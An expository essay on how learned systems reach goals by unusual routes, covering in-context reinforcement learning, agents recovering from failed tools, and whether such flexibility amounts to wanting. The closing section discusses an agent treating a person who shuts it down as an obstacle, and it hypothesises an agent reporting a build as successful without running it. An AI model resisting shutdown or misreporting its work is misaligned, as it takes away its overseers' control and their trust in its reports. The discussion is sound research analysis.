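Small losses can also add up over a long task. Duan and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between options directly, as part of a customer-service agent. Jev chose each action, and a language model filled in the details and wrote the replies. The agent completed 66.1 per cent of its tasks, against 77.6 per cent when the language model also chose the actions. The tasks took about 13 turns, so an extra 1.2 per cent chance of a fatal mistake per turn would explain the drop. With Jev, the median task took 161 seconds instead of 267, but the slowest tasks took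 longer because mistakes led to repeated attempts. Jev's maker has not published its training method, so this is not a clean test of distillation.

Even shortening the reasoning can be harmful. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) describes a form of self-distillation that made an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model reason more briefly but do worse on competition mathematics unlike its training problems. The training had removed many of the model's expressions of uncertainty, some of which may have helped it reason.

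### A running total without the steps

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, studied the loss on unfamiliar inputs in a much simpler task. The network reads a list of numbers and keeps a running total that starts again from zero whenever it reaches a limit, like the hours on a clock. If the limit is 7, the list 3, 5, 6 gives the totals 3, 1, 0. Training on the final total alone failed, but training on all the totals worked well, even on lists unlike those in training. The researchers then removed the intermediate totals from the training examples one at a time, until the network had to give the last total directly.

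The resulting networks were often almost perfect on familiar kinds of list. They were much less reliable on lists with unusually large or small sums, and did worse on these as more steps disappeared.

Wide networks did better than deep ones of the same size, and even a single layer could be enough. This suggests that training had not packed one written step into each layer, since deep networks should then have done best. The networks had probably found a shortcut that works on the whole list at once, which would explain the failures. To write the next total, a network only has to combine two numbers from 0 to 6, and there are 49 such pairs. To give the final total for 25 numbers directly, it may have to handle any sum from 0 to 150. About 95 per cent of random lists have sums between 55 and 95, so training includes few examples of the rest.

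The loss is not inevitable. Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn, by the same gradual removal of steps, to tell whether a hidden selection of its inputs contains an odd or even number of ones. After training, it directly gives the right answer for every possible input. But they built the rule for odd and even numbers into this network, whereas the networks in their experiments had to learn the corresponding rule from examples.

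Developers can also train one model to do both. Li and colleagues trained a model on a mix of full reasoning for difficult questions and direct answers for easier ones. It scored 38.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond when they forced it to reason at length and 34.5 per cent when they told it to answer directly. When they asked it to think carefully but did not force it to reason, it scored 35.1 per cent and wrote about a quarter as much as when they forced it. The model could still improve its answers by reasoning, but it often didn't reason when that would have helped.

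## In-context reinforcement learning: adapting without search or retraining

A chess network that blunders will make the same blunder if the position comes up again, because its weights are fixed and its only input is the current position. In-context reinforcement learning also keeps the weights fixed, but it gives the network a record of what it has done in the present task and what happened. If training has gone well, the network does better as the record grows. In symbols, the action $a_t$ depends on the present state $s_t$ and the record $C_t$:

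$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t,C_t),\qquad C_{t+1}=C_t\ \text{followed by}\ (s_t,a_t,r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) suggests testing this ability by giving a network the same observation with two different records and checking whether its behaviour changes as the records imply.

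### A corridor that turns out to be closed

Suppose an agent starts every episode, or attempt, at the door to a corridor. Food is 3 steps away through the corridor and 7 steps away by another route. The corridor was open in 80 per cent of the training tasks, and it stays open or closed throughout each task. Even when the corridor is open, the door sticks on one push in ten. A failed push uses up one step.

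Each failed push adds an entry to the record in which the agent pushed and stayed where it was. After $k$ failed pushes and no successful ones, the chance that the corridor is open is

$$P(\text{open}\mid k)=\frac{0.8\times 0.1^k}{0.8\times 0.1^k+0.2}.$$

This probability is 80 per cent at the start, 28.6 per cent after one failure and 3.8 per cent after two. After one failure, pushing again and then going round if necessary takes 6.7 steps on average, slightly fewer than the 7 steps needed to go round at once. After two failures, another push would raise the average to 7.8. To keep the current episode short, the agent should therefore go round after two failed pushes. The next episode starts at the same door, but the record now contains two failures, so the agent goes round immediately.

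If the agent had ten more episodes, a third push would be worthwhile, because an open corridor would save about four steps in each one. A good learner has to weigh the effort of finding something out against how useful it will be later.

Training on thousands of such tasks could compile the result of this arithmetic into a rule, such as "go round after two failures", so the network wouldn't have to do the arithmetic when it acts. A printed table could hold the same rule if it had a column for the record of past attempts. An agent following the rule stops trying the corridor without predicting where either route leads or changing its weights.

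### Learning to learn

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on many related tasks, each lasting several episodes. With each observation, the network also received its last action and reward. It kept its internal state between episodes, and the researchers reset that state only when the task changed. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all of a task's episodes, so exploring in the first episode could increase that total by improving performance in the second. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, which *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as slow learning in the weights combined with fast adaptation in the internal state.

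In one experiment, the network trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two episodes in each. In new mazes of the same size, its successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. It usually retained the target's location, but occasionally lost it and explored again. With further episodes, the average rose to about 43 steps.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, independently developed much the same method. Many of their tasks were bandits, in which the agent chooses among several slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. One bandit had 11 arms. Nine paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid an amount, at most 1, that showed which arm paid 5. The network learned to pull the informative arm first and then the best arm on its four remaining turns. In another task, networks saw two unfamiliar pictures, only one of which brought a reward.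 After a single choice, the successfully trained networks picked the rewarded picture every time.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that such a network approximates the best possible strategy for its range of tasks if it is expressive enough and training finds the best weights. Training does not always find them. On a bandit with 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and Schulman's network earned a total reward of 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index, a near-optimal method. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it did equally well, so it was capable of the better strategy.

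### Imitating a learner

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to imitate the process of learning. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first attempts to its final policy. The transformer then learned to predict each action from the history before it. Because the actions in these histories gradually improve, predicting the next one accurately means choosing a slightly better action than those already recorded.

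In one task, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark nine-by-nine room. The key and door had 6,561 possible combinations of positions, and training included fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer became nearly optimal on mostly new combinations. A transformer that had learned only from fully trained experts usually failed to explore. Nearly optimal learning also required a record of two to four episodes.

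Tests in the dark rooms ran for 1,000 episodes, so adaptation was slower than in the two-episode mazes. But the transformer needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. Laskin and colleagues could speed up its adaptation by keeping only every tenth episode of the training histories, so that each step in the record showed more progress.

With AdA (Adaptive Agent), DeepMind returned to training by reward, on a much wider range of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the training environment, XLand 2.0, which generates three-dimensional worlds and games, sometimes with other players. A task may require experimenting, using tools or dividing labour, and some of its rules may be hidden. The agent keeps its memory when the world resets between trials, and its designers aimed for it to adapt within a few trials.

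### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler way to train such a network. Each training example for their decision-pretrained transformer consists of some recorded moves from a task, a current state and the best action in that state. The network learns to predict that action, so the recorded moves no longer have to show an agent improving.

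One network was trained to find 80 different goals in a dark ten-by-ten room and tested on the other 20. Given a record of random moves that had earned an average total reward of 1.1, the network earned 61.5. If the record included even one arrival at the goal, the network went straight there. It could also start with an empty record and explore, although training had never rewarded exploration.

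In the corridor example, the best action is to push if the corridor is open and to go round if it is closed. A network that has only learned to predict the best action will give "push" a probability of 80 per cent at first, 28.6 per cent after one failure and 3.8 per cent after two. If the network chooses its actions according to these probabilities, it explores by trying the door while it might be open, and stops when that becomes unlikely.

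This method is called posterior sampling. The agent in effect guesses which task it is in, choosing likelier tasks more often, and then does what would be best if the guess were right. Lee and colleagues proved that a slightly modified version of their network does exactly this if it fits its training data perfectly. Posterior sampling is a good strategy but not always the best one. In the corridor, an agent using it goes round without trying the door on one task in five.

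### Shortcuts that the network had not been shown

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined what a decision-pretrained transformer computes. They trained separate copies of a three-layer network on two kinds of task: a five-by-five grid with a reward on one square, and a tree-shaped maze with seven levels and a reward at the tip of one branch. The network learned from a record of a simulated animal wandering more or less at random, instead of from the network's own trials.

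The network receives each place as a list of ten numbers. These lists are new in every task, although nearby places get similar ones. In the grids, the network could often go directly to the reward from elsewhere when the record contained only one encounter with it. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms did considerably worse on average, even when Fang and Rajan let them train on the same record until they stopped improving.

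In a further test, the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward. The network took the shortest route in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random moves. This route often crossed squares missing from the record. The tests used only two arrangements of start, goal and recorded route, each with 100 different sets of number lists.

Fang and Rajan then looked for stored values and planning, the two usual explanations. An agent that relies on stored values needs estimates that rise all the way to the reward. In the tree mazes, probes could read such values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, although a route can be 12 steps long. In the grids, the probes could read values everywhere, but these values matched the straight-line distance to the reward better than the number of moves. The agent can't move diagonally, so the probes were probably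 picking up the network's map of the grid.

To look for planning, the researchers measured how much each entry in the record influenced the network's choice of action. Entries near the agent's position and near the reward had a strong influence, while those in between had almost none. The researchers also hid the entries for one place at a time from the network while it was choosing. Hiding places in the middle of the route made little difference, although a network that was tracing the route step by step as it chose would have needed those entries.

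### A bearing in the grid, marked memories in the tree

In the grids, the network seems to work out a direction and follow it:

1. It links neighbouring squares in the record and builds a map. By the second layer, a probe could usually locate the agent to within one square.
2. It compares the agent's position with the reward's and computes the angle between them. Hiding the entries near either place did most damage in the second layer, where this comparison appears to happen.
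3. It picks the move closest to that angle.

If the reward is three squares to the right and one up, the angle is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the network moves right. This resembles the goal compass in the network trained on Manhattan's streets. It also explains the shortcuts, because a direction is just as useful on an unvisited square, as long as the network can locate the square.

The tree mazes allow a different shortcut, because only six of the 127 places in the full maze, those on the way from the root to the reward, require the agent to go down a branch. Everywhere else, except at the reward itself, the best move is back towards the root. The network starts from the reward and links recorded steps backwards to the root, marking the entries on this path. To choose a move, it checks whether any marked entry involves the agent's current place. If one does, it takes the left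 or right turn from that entry. Otherwise it goes back towards the root.

Fang and Rajan tested this by restricting which entries the last layer could use. The network still chose correctly when the layer could use only entries about the current location, as long as those entries were on the marked path. This was true even when the entries recorded a step away from the reward, because the network had also computed how to reverse each step. Its choices got worse when the entries were off the path.

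Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy is neither planning nor ordinary value learning, and contrast this with earlier claims that planning emerges in such networks. One source they cite is a paper by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, whose network produced the choice pattern usually taken for planning on a version of the two-step task. But Wang and colleagues themselves suspected a simpler explanation, the habit that Akam and colleagues described. That habit would have been enough to produce the pattern because the transition probabilities in Wang's task never changed. Fang and Rajan also accept that other tasks might lead to more conventional planning, as Sokoban apparently did.

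The tests for planning cover only the computation that starts from the agent's current position. Joining steps from the reward back to the root is a way of finding a route, and in the tree mazes the network does this while it processes the record. That part of the computation has no access to the agent's position, so its result can be used from any starting point. Whether this counts as planning depends on whether "the moment of choice" includes reading the record. Like the successor representation, the marked entries store part of the answer in advance, but the network creates them anew for each task.

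Neither task required a detour. The grids had no walls and the same layout every time, and a network that headed straight for the reward would walk into any wall in the way. A tree has only one route between any two places, so closing it leaves no alternative. The shortcuts show that the network can combine its memories flexibly, but such an agent might still fail when its path is blocked.

### A learning rule or a search through trials

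In-context reinforcement learning can be seen as a learning rule that training compiled into the agent, which now applies it to the history in its context. It can also be seen as a search in which the agent tests possibilities in the world instead of in a model.

Theory supports the idea of a compiled learning rule, at least for predicting values. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified transformer that estimates how much reward will follow from each state under a fixed policy. They started from a result that Wang and others had proved in another 2025 paper: with suitable weights, each layer performs one round of temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for a state towards the reward there plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In the simplest case, with the rewards $r$, transition probabilities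 $T$ and discount factor $\gamma$ defined as for the successor representation, the estimates $v_l$ after $l$ layers follow the rule

$$v_{l+1}=r+\gamma Tv_l,\qquad v_0=0.$$

Applying this $L$ times gives

$$v_L=r+\gamma Tr+\dots+\gamma^{L-1}T^{L-1}r,$$

so each extra layer takes in rewards one step further ahead. Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that the estimates approach the true values as the number of layers grows. If every step brings the same reward and $\gamma$ is 0.9, ten layers account for 65 per cent of the true value and 44 layers for 99 per cent.

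Wang, Chandra and Zhang also proved that these weights give the lowest possible training loss. This helps explain why training might produce them, though it doesn't guarantee that training will find them rather than other weights that do equally well. The proof doesn't cover choosing actions. In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest that choices change in a similar way, with the record making rewarded actions more likely, but they present this as an interpretation, not a proof.

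The dark rooms fit the idea of a search through trials because the goal is invisible and the agent can find it only by moving. In Laskin and colleagues' simplest room, the agent started each 20-step episode at the centre of 81 squares, so visiting all the others would take at least four episodes. The record keeps it from wasting steps on squares it has already ruled out. However, real trials have consequences that simulated ones don't. A Sokoban player who learns by actually pushing a box into a corner loses the level, while one who imagines the move first can reject it and keep playing.

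The two descriptions are compatible, because a compiled rule can determine which trials to make. But trial and error can't explain why an agent takes a good route that doesn't appear in its record, as Fang and Rajan's network did when it took shortcuts. In another example, Lee and colleagues trained a network on expert routes for two of three possible tasks in a room, then gave it those routes as its record and tested it on the third task. The network combined parts of the routes into a new one that led to the third goal. In such cases, the network must be using the record to infer something about places or moves that the record doesn't directly cover. Fang and Rajan's grid network did this using a bearing, without comparing any routes.

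### When the task is unlike training

A compiled learning rule carries assumptions from its training tasks. Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained some networks on pairs of arms whose reward probabilities always summed to one. These networks learned quickly because every pull gave information about both arms. On pairs with independent reward probabilities, they did worse than a network trained on independent pairs.

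A network trained to imitate a learning algorithm may adapt more generally than one trained directly on reward. Laskin and colleagues trained networks on ten-armed bandits in which the odd-numbered arms held the reward 95 per cent of the time, then tested them on bandits in which the even-numbered arms held it 95 per cent of the time. The transformer that had imitated a standard bandit algorithm did nearly as well as that algorithm, while the networks trained directly on reward did not adapt. A likely reason is that the algorithm did not favour odd-numbered arms, so the transformer had no such bias to copy, whereas a network trained on reward gets more of it in training by favouring those arms.

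Lee and colleagues' theory puts a number on the mismatch. Regret is the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, they proved that the expected regret over $K$ episodes grows no faster than about

$$\mathcal{C}\,H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $\mathcal{C}$ is an upper limit on how many times more common any task is in testing than in training. If a task makes up one in a thousand training tasks and one in ten test tasks, $\mathcal{C}$ must be at least 100. If the task never occurs in training, no finite $\mathcal{C}$ exists and the guarantee disappears. The network may still succeed, as it did with the 20 new goals, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

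### When the task changes midway

The agent's record of past attempts can become misleading if the environment changes during the task. If the closed corridor reopens after the agent has stopped trying it, the agent keeps going round and collects no new evidence about the door, so its two old failures continue to count against pushing. If corridors never reopened in training, the agent had no reason to learn to check.

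Run and Ding call this a problem of context validity, because the agent has to judge which parts of its record still describe the world. They point out that the usual tests measure average improvement on new but unchanging tasks, so they can't show whether an agent recovers after conditions change. They recommend measuring how far performance drops after a change, how quickly it recovers, and whether the agent can reuse old experience if the earlier conditions return.

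Training can also compile a response to change, if it includes changes. Suppose that in training, each closed corridor had a 10 per cent chance of reopening per episode and then stayed open. Seven episodes after an agent found a corridor closed, the chance that it had reopened would be $1-0.9^7$, or 52 per cent, and a well-trained agent would try it again. Wang and Kurth-Nelson found this kind of adjustment in a network playing a bandit task whose payouts changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network gave more weight to recent results when payouts were changing quickly, although it had to infer the speed from its rewards.

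The record has limited length, and many systems drop the oldest entries when it is full. Once the two failures at the door had dropped out, the agent would push again, which would help if the corridor had reopened but otherwise waste steps.

Adaptation can be unstable even when the task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained by Algorithm Distillation sometimes got sharply worse during a test. They trained a transformer to predict both its next action and its future reward, and added each prediction to the record. On one set of grid tasks, this raised the average score from 0.865 to 0.902.

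### Where the end is represented

Unlike the Sokoban agent, in-context learners receive each reward as an input, and their behaviour depends on it. When Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained networks without the reward input, the networks did no better than chance on any of the bandits. When Fang and Rajan removed the rewards from the record of a tree maze, their network mostly moved back towards the root.

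In Fang and Rajan's grids, the represented end is the reward's location, which the network infers from the record and uses to choose its direction. The weights contain a procedure for finding this location and heading there, but they can't contain the location itself because it differs from task to task. Giving the same network a different record therefore changes its end, and clearing the record removes the end. This makes its destination much easier to change than the Sokoban agent's.

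The procedure is harder to change, and it need not involve seeking reward as such. Decision-pretrained transformers learn only to predict the actions that researchers have labelled as best. If the labels had been moves away from the reward, the same record would have sent the network in the opposite direction. Such a network uses a reward in the record as a clue to which action would be labelled best. An experimenter could test how much the agent relies on this clue by adding a reward to the record for a square that never gave one. If the agent went to that square, its goal would be the place marked as rewarded in the record, whether or not it could gain anything there.

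## Language-model agents when the usual route is blocked

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads the task and the record so far, then writes a command, such as a request to run a program or look up an order. The surrounding program carries out the command and adds the result to the record. As with in-context reinforcement learning, the weights normally stay fixed while the record grows. But a language model can also write out its reasoning before it acts, so its flexibility can come from a single forward pass, written reasoning, or repeated attempts.

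Suppose a user asks an agent to build a program from source code, and the build stops because the machine lacks a library for reading images. The usual fix is to install the library. Public discussions of programming often mention this error and its fix, so the model can write the install command without comparing alternatives, using one forward pass per word or part of a word.

The installation then fails because the machine has no internet connection. Before its next command, the model writes that the disk may already hold a copy of the library, and that the program might build without image support but the user probably needs images. It decides to look for a copy. This is online search if the written comparison determines the command.

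The agent finds a copy, but a build error shows that it is too old. The version was not in the record, so the agent could learn this only by checking the copy or trying it. The result goes into the record, and the agent tries another remedy.

The user states the goal, a working program, in a request that stays in the record throughout. A different request would direct the same weights to a different goal, though whether a goal supplied this way counts as something the agent wants is a separate question.

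### Planning without writing anything down

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead a model can plan when it has to answer immediately. In their puzzle, several chains of equal length branch from the same starting point. The model receives all the links and the last point of one chain, and has to name the first point after the start on that chain. The chains look alike near the start, so the model has to trace the links through to the end. In the build example, the links might show which packages have to be installed before others, and the model would have to name the first one to install.

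With its written reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 beat chance on chains of up to five links, or up to seven when its prompt included worked examples. The test was lenient, because each length was tried with five different numbers of chains and a model passed if it did reliably better than guessing on any one of them.

Training helped less than one might expect. A transformer with 1.6 million weights learned to solve chains of three links, and the largest models Xu and colleagues trained learned to solve chains of five. None learned to solve chains of six when trained only on chains of that length.

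The architecture allows longer lookahead. Ma and Sojoudi's hand-built networks look much further ahead with only a few layers, and Saparov and others showed in 2025 that small transformers can learn at least 15 steps if their training mixes short problems with long ones. Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single length and only on the final answer, so it could not build up the method from easier cases. Some models that had learned shorter chains could then solve longer ones, up to eight links, which they could not learn directly. On longer chains, 95 per cent of the smallest language model's wrong answers were points further along the correct chain, apparently because it started tracing back from the end and stopped too soon.

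Reasoning in writing made the puzzle easy for the models. Models that learned to list the links from the end back to the start solved chains of 20 links, the longest in the study, after only 20 training updates.

Models also plan a little when they write ordinary text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports a study of Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. When a model was about to write "an accountant", it already had an internal representation of "accountant", which made it choose "an" over "a". The word "accountant" is a represented end here, on a very small scale. This ability to plan grew with model size. When writing rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

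A single forward pass can still handle many ordinary obstacles, because they come with cues that the chain puzzle lacks. The build error includes the name of the missing library, and the model has learned the fix in training. The puzzle figures measure how far a model can work through an unfamiliar chain, which matters mostly when the familiar fix fails.

### One substitute tool or a different chain of tools

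Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested what agents do when a tool fails. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use simulated tools for jobs such as converting currencies, booking flights and sending email. In each task, they made one of the tools the agent used fail. The failures were temporary or permanent. Some came with an error message, while others returned correctly formatted but obviously wrong data, such as a negative price.

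An agent counted as recovering if it retried after a temporary failure, found another route, or stopped and reported the problem when there was no other route. The table shows how often agents recovered from permanent failures that produced an error message, when the prompt had not warned them about failures.

| Model | No other route | Direct substitute available | Different chain of tools needed |
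|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.3% | 68.1% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 64.4% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1% | 64.9% | 11.1% |

An agent may only need the habit of looking for a tool with a similar description to find a direct substitute, but to find a different chain it has to work out which tools would together produce the same result. The tasks in the last column are not much harder in themselves, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 79 per cent of them when nothing failed, compared with 81 per cent of the tasks with a direct substitute.

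Zhu and colleagues also tried telling the agent in its prompt that tools might fail, that different combinations of tools might work, and that it should stop if none did. GPT-5.5 then stopped correctly in 85.7 per cent of the tasks with no other route, up from 19.1 per cent. But where a different chain of tools would have worked, its recovery rate fell from 11.1 to 5.2 per cent. The added instructions seem to have made it more likely to stop without making it better at finding another route. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved in both cases, though only from 38.4 to 41.0 per cent where it needed a different chain.

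Failures without an error message were harder still to recover from. An agent that doesn't notice an obstacle has no reason to look for another route. Even with the warning, the nine models in the study recovered from 81 per cent of temporary failures that came with a message but only 28 per cent of those without one. For permanent failures, the figures were 38 and 18 per cent.

Better error messages help agents recover from faults. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an experiment that added a note to each faulty result, naming what was wrong and which tools could help. This raised success on ToolMaze from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent across four models. Diagnosing the fault and choosing a tool are therefore part of the difficulty, but agents still failed most tasks when the note gave them much of this information.

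### Stopping while a route is still open

In ToolMaze the agent can see all the tools it might need, but in *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) it has to search for them. The benchmark has 1,665 tools and 327 questions about retail orders. The agent describes the information it has or wants, and a search returns matching tools. Every question takes at least five different tools to answer. In the blocked version, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the useful tools with faulty or misleading ones, but always left at least one working route.

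GPT-5.4 answered 51.9 per cent of the questions correctly when nothing was blocked. Its score fell to about 30 per cent when only one route remained, and to 11.4 per cent when that route was the longest. Part of this last drop must come from the route's length, since the agents also did worse on longer tasks when nothing was blocked.

GPT-5.4 ended about four-fifths of its failed attempts at blocked tasks by stating that it could not find the answer, although it had been told in its prompt that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash more often kept searching without making progress. When Liu and colleagues told agents to continue after a wrong answer, up to five times per task, most models gained less than five percentage points.

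The agents often found a useful tool and then failed to use it. In failed attempts at blocked tasks, 71.1 per cent of the calls that made no progress came after the agent had found a tool that would have helped. Agents tended to use tools from their latest searches and neglect those they had found earlier, even though the earlier tools were still in their records. A breadth-first search would have kept track of them.

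Agents also passed bad data on to later tools. In one of the silent faults that Liu and colleagues describe, a tool gives the status of a refund as "tuna". Agents used the false value as an input to a later tool after 42.2 per cent of the silent faults, but they never used an explicit error message in this way.

Both benchmarks use simulated tools, and Liu and colleagues' tasks all come from retail. The models tested date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may recover more often. The contrast between short and long detours is probably more reliable than any single percentage, because it appears in both studies and across several companies' models.

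### Exploring by trial

An agent that can't predict which remedy will work has to try some. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, March 2026) tested how well language models choose what to try next. The model explores a hidden tree with 64 endpoints, eight of which hold rewards of different sizes. At each turn it visits one place, receives a rough estimate of the average reward beyond it, and learns which places come next. It can then visit any place it has learned about but not yet visited. It has 50 turns, too few to visit all 126 places beyond the start.

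The language models found the largest reward less often than established search algorithms. Qwen3-8B did about as well as an algorithm that chose its next place at random, and worse when it wrote out its reasoning first. The other models were versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models.

As with the chain puzzle, the architecture did not prevent search. Kim and colleagues proved that a three-layer transformer can exactly carry out a simple search rule that always continues from the most promising place found so far. They also trained Qwen3-8B on records of searches for a path from one academic paper to another through shared authors. Its success rate on new pairs of papers rose from 26.2 to 50.0 per cent. Letting an external search algorithm choose the next paper raised the rate only to 54.8 per cent, a difference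 well within the margin of error.

### Keeping experience in the record or in the weights

When an agent finds a way round an obstacle, it can keep what it learned in its record, or a developer can train the lesson into its weights. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for customer-service agents whose tools often failed. It separated tasks the agent could solve by retrying, tasks that required another tool, and tasks it could not complete. When failures are random, an agent that always retries looks skilful whenever the fault happens to clear.

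On new retail tasks with failing tools, a small Qwen3 model succeeded 20.1 per cent of the time. Its success rate rose to 36.9 per cent when Chen and colleagues gave it notes on which tools could replace which and how often agents had recovered from each kind of error. Reinforcement learning on tasks with failures raised the rate to 26.4 per cent without the notes and 40.8 per cent with them. Training had compiled some skill at recovery into the weights, but the notes helped more. They also contained knowledge that the agent would otherwise have had to discover itself.

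In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues tested an agent that could learn only from its own experience. The agent, Qwen3.5-9B, was given 109 tasks across four environments. It had to fix faults in one software library, manage files through an app's commands, take measurements in a simulated laboratory and correct database queries. The tasks in each environment came one after another, and the researchers scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier ones.

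The agent adapted through the record by keeping copies of its earlier attempts and their results, and through the weights by using reinforcement learning, which made its better attempts at each task more likely. The table shows the share of tasks it solved with the method of selecting past attempts that worked best on average.

| Adaptation | All four environments | Database queries only |
|---|---|---|
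| None | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Weights | 37.0% | 33.1% |
| Record | 49.4% | 32.7% |
| Both | 51.6% | 36.3% |

With earlier attempts in its record, the agent no longer had to rediscover how each environment worked. When it managed files, for example, it almost stopped looking up the documentation. But it also skipped checks that the current task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a correction without first running a query. Adding reinforcement learning brought back much of this checking but not most of the lookups. A second way of changing the weights, which trained the agent to imitate how it acted when given extra hints, did not help on its own.

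A remembered solution can thus work much like a habit. The agent reuses the route that succeeded before and skips the steps that might reveal that the situation is different. Mirtaheri and colleagues did not change any environment partway through, so they did not test whether the agent would notice a newly blocked route. An agent that had stopped checking would probably notice late. For example, after several successful builds, it might install the usual library and report success without running the build.

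### When written reasoning only looks like search

In the build example, the model wrote down two remedies, weighed them and chose one. It could have written the same words without searching. Many troubleshooting guides list these remedies, and the model may repeat such a list step by step without predicting what each remedy would do on this machine. It may also have favoured looking for a copy from its first forward pass, and then written reasons that supported that choice.

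*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's upcoming reasoning could be predicted from its internal activity. For the next two steps, the correct token was among the top five predictions more than half the time. Predictions further ahead worked only on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. The model therefore seems to have no detailed plan for its reasoning when it starts to write, though it could already have settled on an answer.

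Better performance with written reasoning does not prove that the model used the steps it wrote, as Valmeekam and colleagues showed with mismatched maze traces. The evidence is stronger when the task needs more steps than the model can manage without writing, and when changing one written step changes the answer accordingly.

An experimenter could test the model on the build by changing its reasoning, before it writes its next command, to say that the copy on the disk is too old. If the model still looks for the copy, its choice did not depend on that part of the text. If it switches to another remedy, the text did affect the choice, but the model might just be moving to the next item on a familiar list.

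To distinguish search from recitation, the experimenter has to create a case where the familiar list of remedies is wrong. Suppose that, according to a note in the project's files, the copy on the disk works only with a different compiler, and switching to that compiler would disable another feature the user asked for. An agent that predicts results could combine the note with the user's request and reject the copy before trying it, while an agent that recites the usual remedies would try it anyway.

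## Does compiled flexibility amount to a goal?

Nearly all the systems described so far can reach their usual end by an unusual route. Some search for the route, some represent the end without searching, and the courier's table for a single depot does neither. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about which systems have a goal, because they disagree about what having a goal requires.

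### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets an undemanding standard in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever the mechanism. People might reasonably start to talk about a blender's goals if it threw out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in, though nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. By this standard, the courier's table counts as wanting to reach the depot, at least a little.

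Soares argues that this kind of wanting comes with the ability to carry out long tasks. Any long plan will run into unexpected obstacles. An agent that changed its target at every obstacle would rarely finish anything, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. That target may differ from the one that training rewarded. Wanting good meals and admiring friends once led fairly reliably to having many descendants, but people with those wants later invented birth control. An agent that is good at overcoming obstacles in general may also treat a person who tries to shut it down as an obstacle.

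Some evidence suggests that adapting to obstacles and completing long tasks go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, and their scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, and an agent that adapts to finish an assigned task may have no aim beyond the assignment.

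The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised much the same objection in the comments on Soares's post. A system may be very good at saying which action would bring about X without wanting X. If it answers equally well about Y, it is skilled at predicting consequences, and the person asking supplies the aim. Language-model agents already get round obstacles in the way Soares describes, but a user can redirect them by changing the prompt. Christiano accused Soares of switching between two senses of "want", because arguments that AI is dangerous usually depend on wants that people can't control or test for.

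A defender of Soares answered that a want people can see and control is still a want, and that whether future systems will have wants of that kind is a separate question. That seems right, but it means that flexibility alone does not show that a system is dangerous. The conclusion about shutdown also requires that the target stay the same when the operators try to change it, and that the operators' actions be among the obstacles the agent can get round. Another commenter pointed out that a chess program does nothing to save the game if someone flips over the board.

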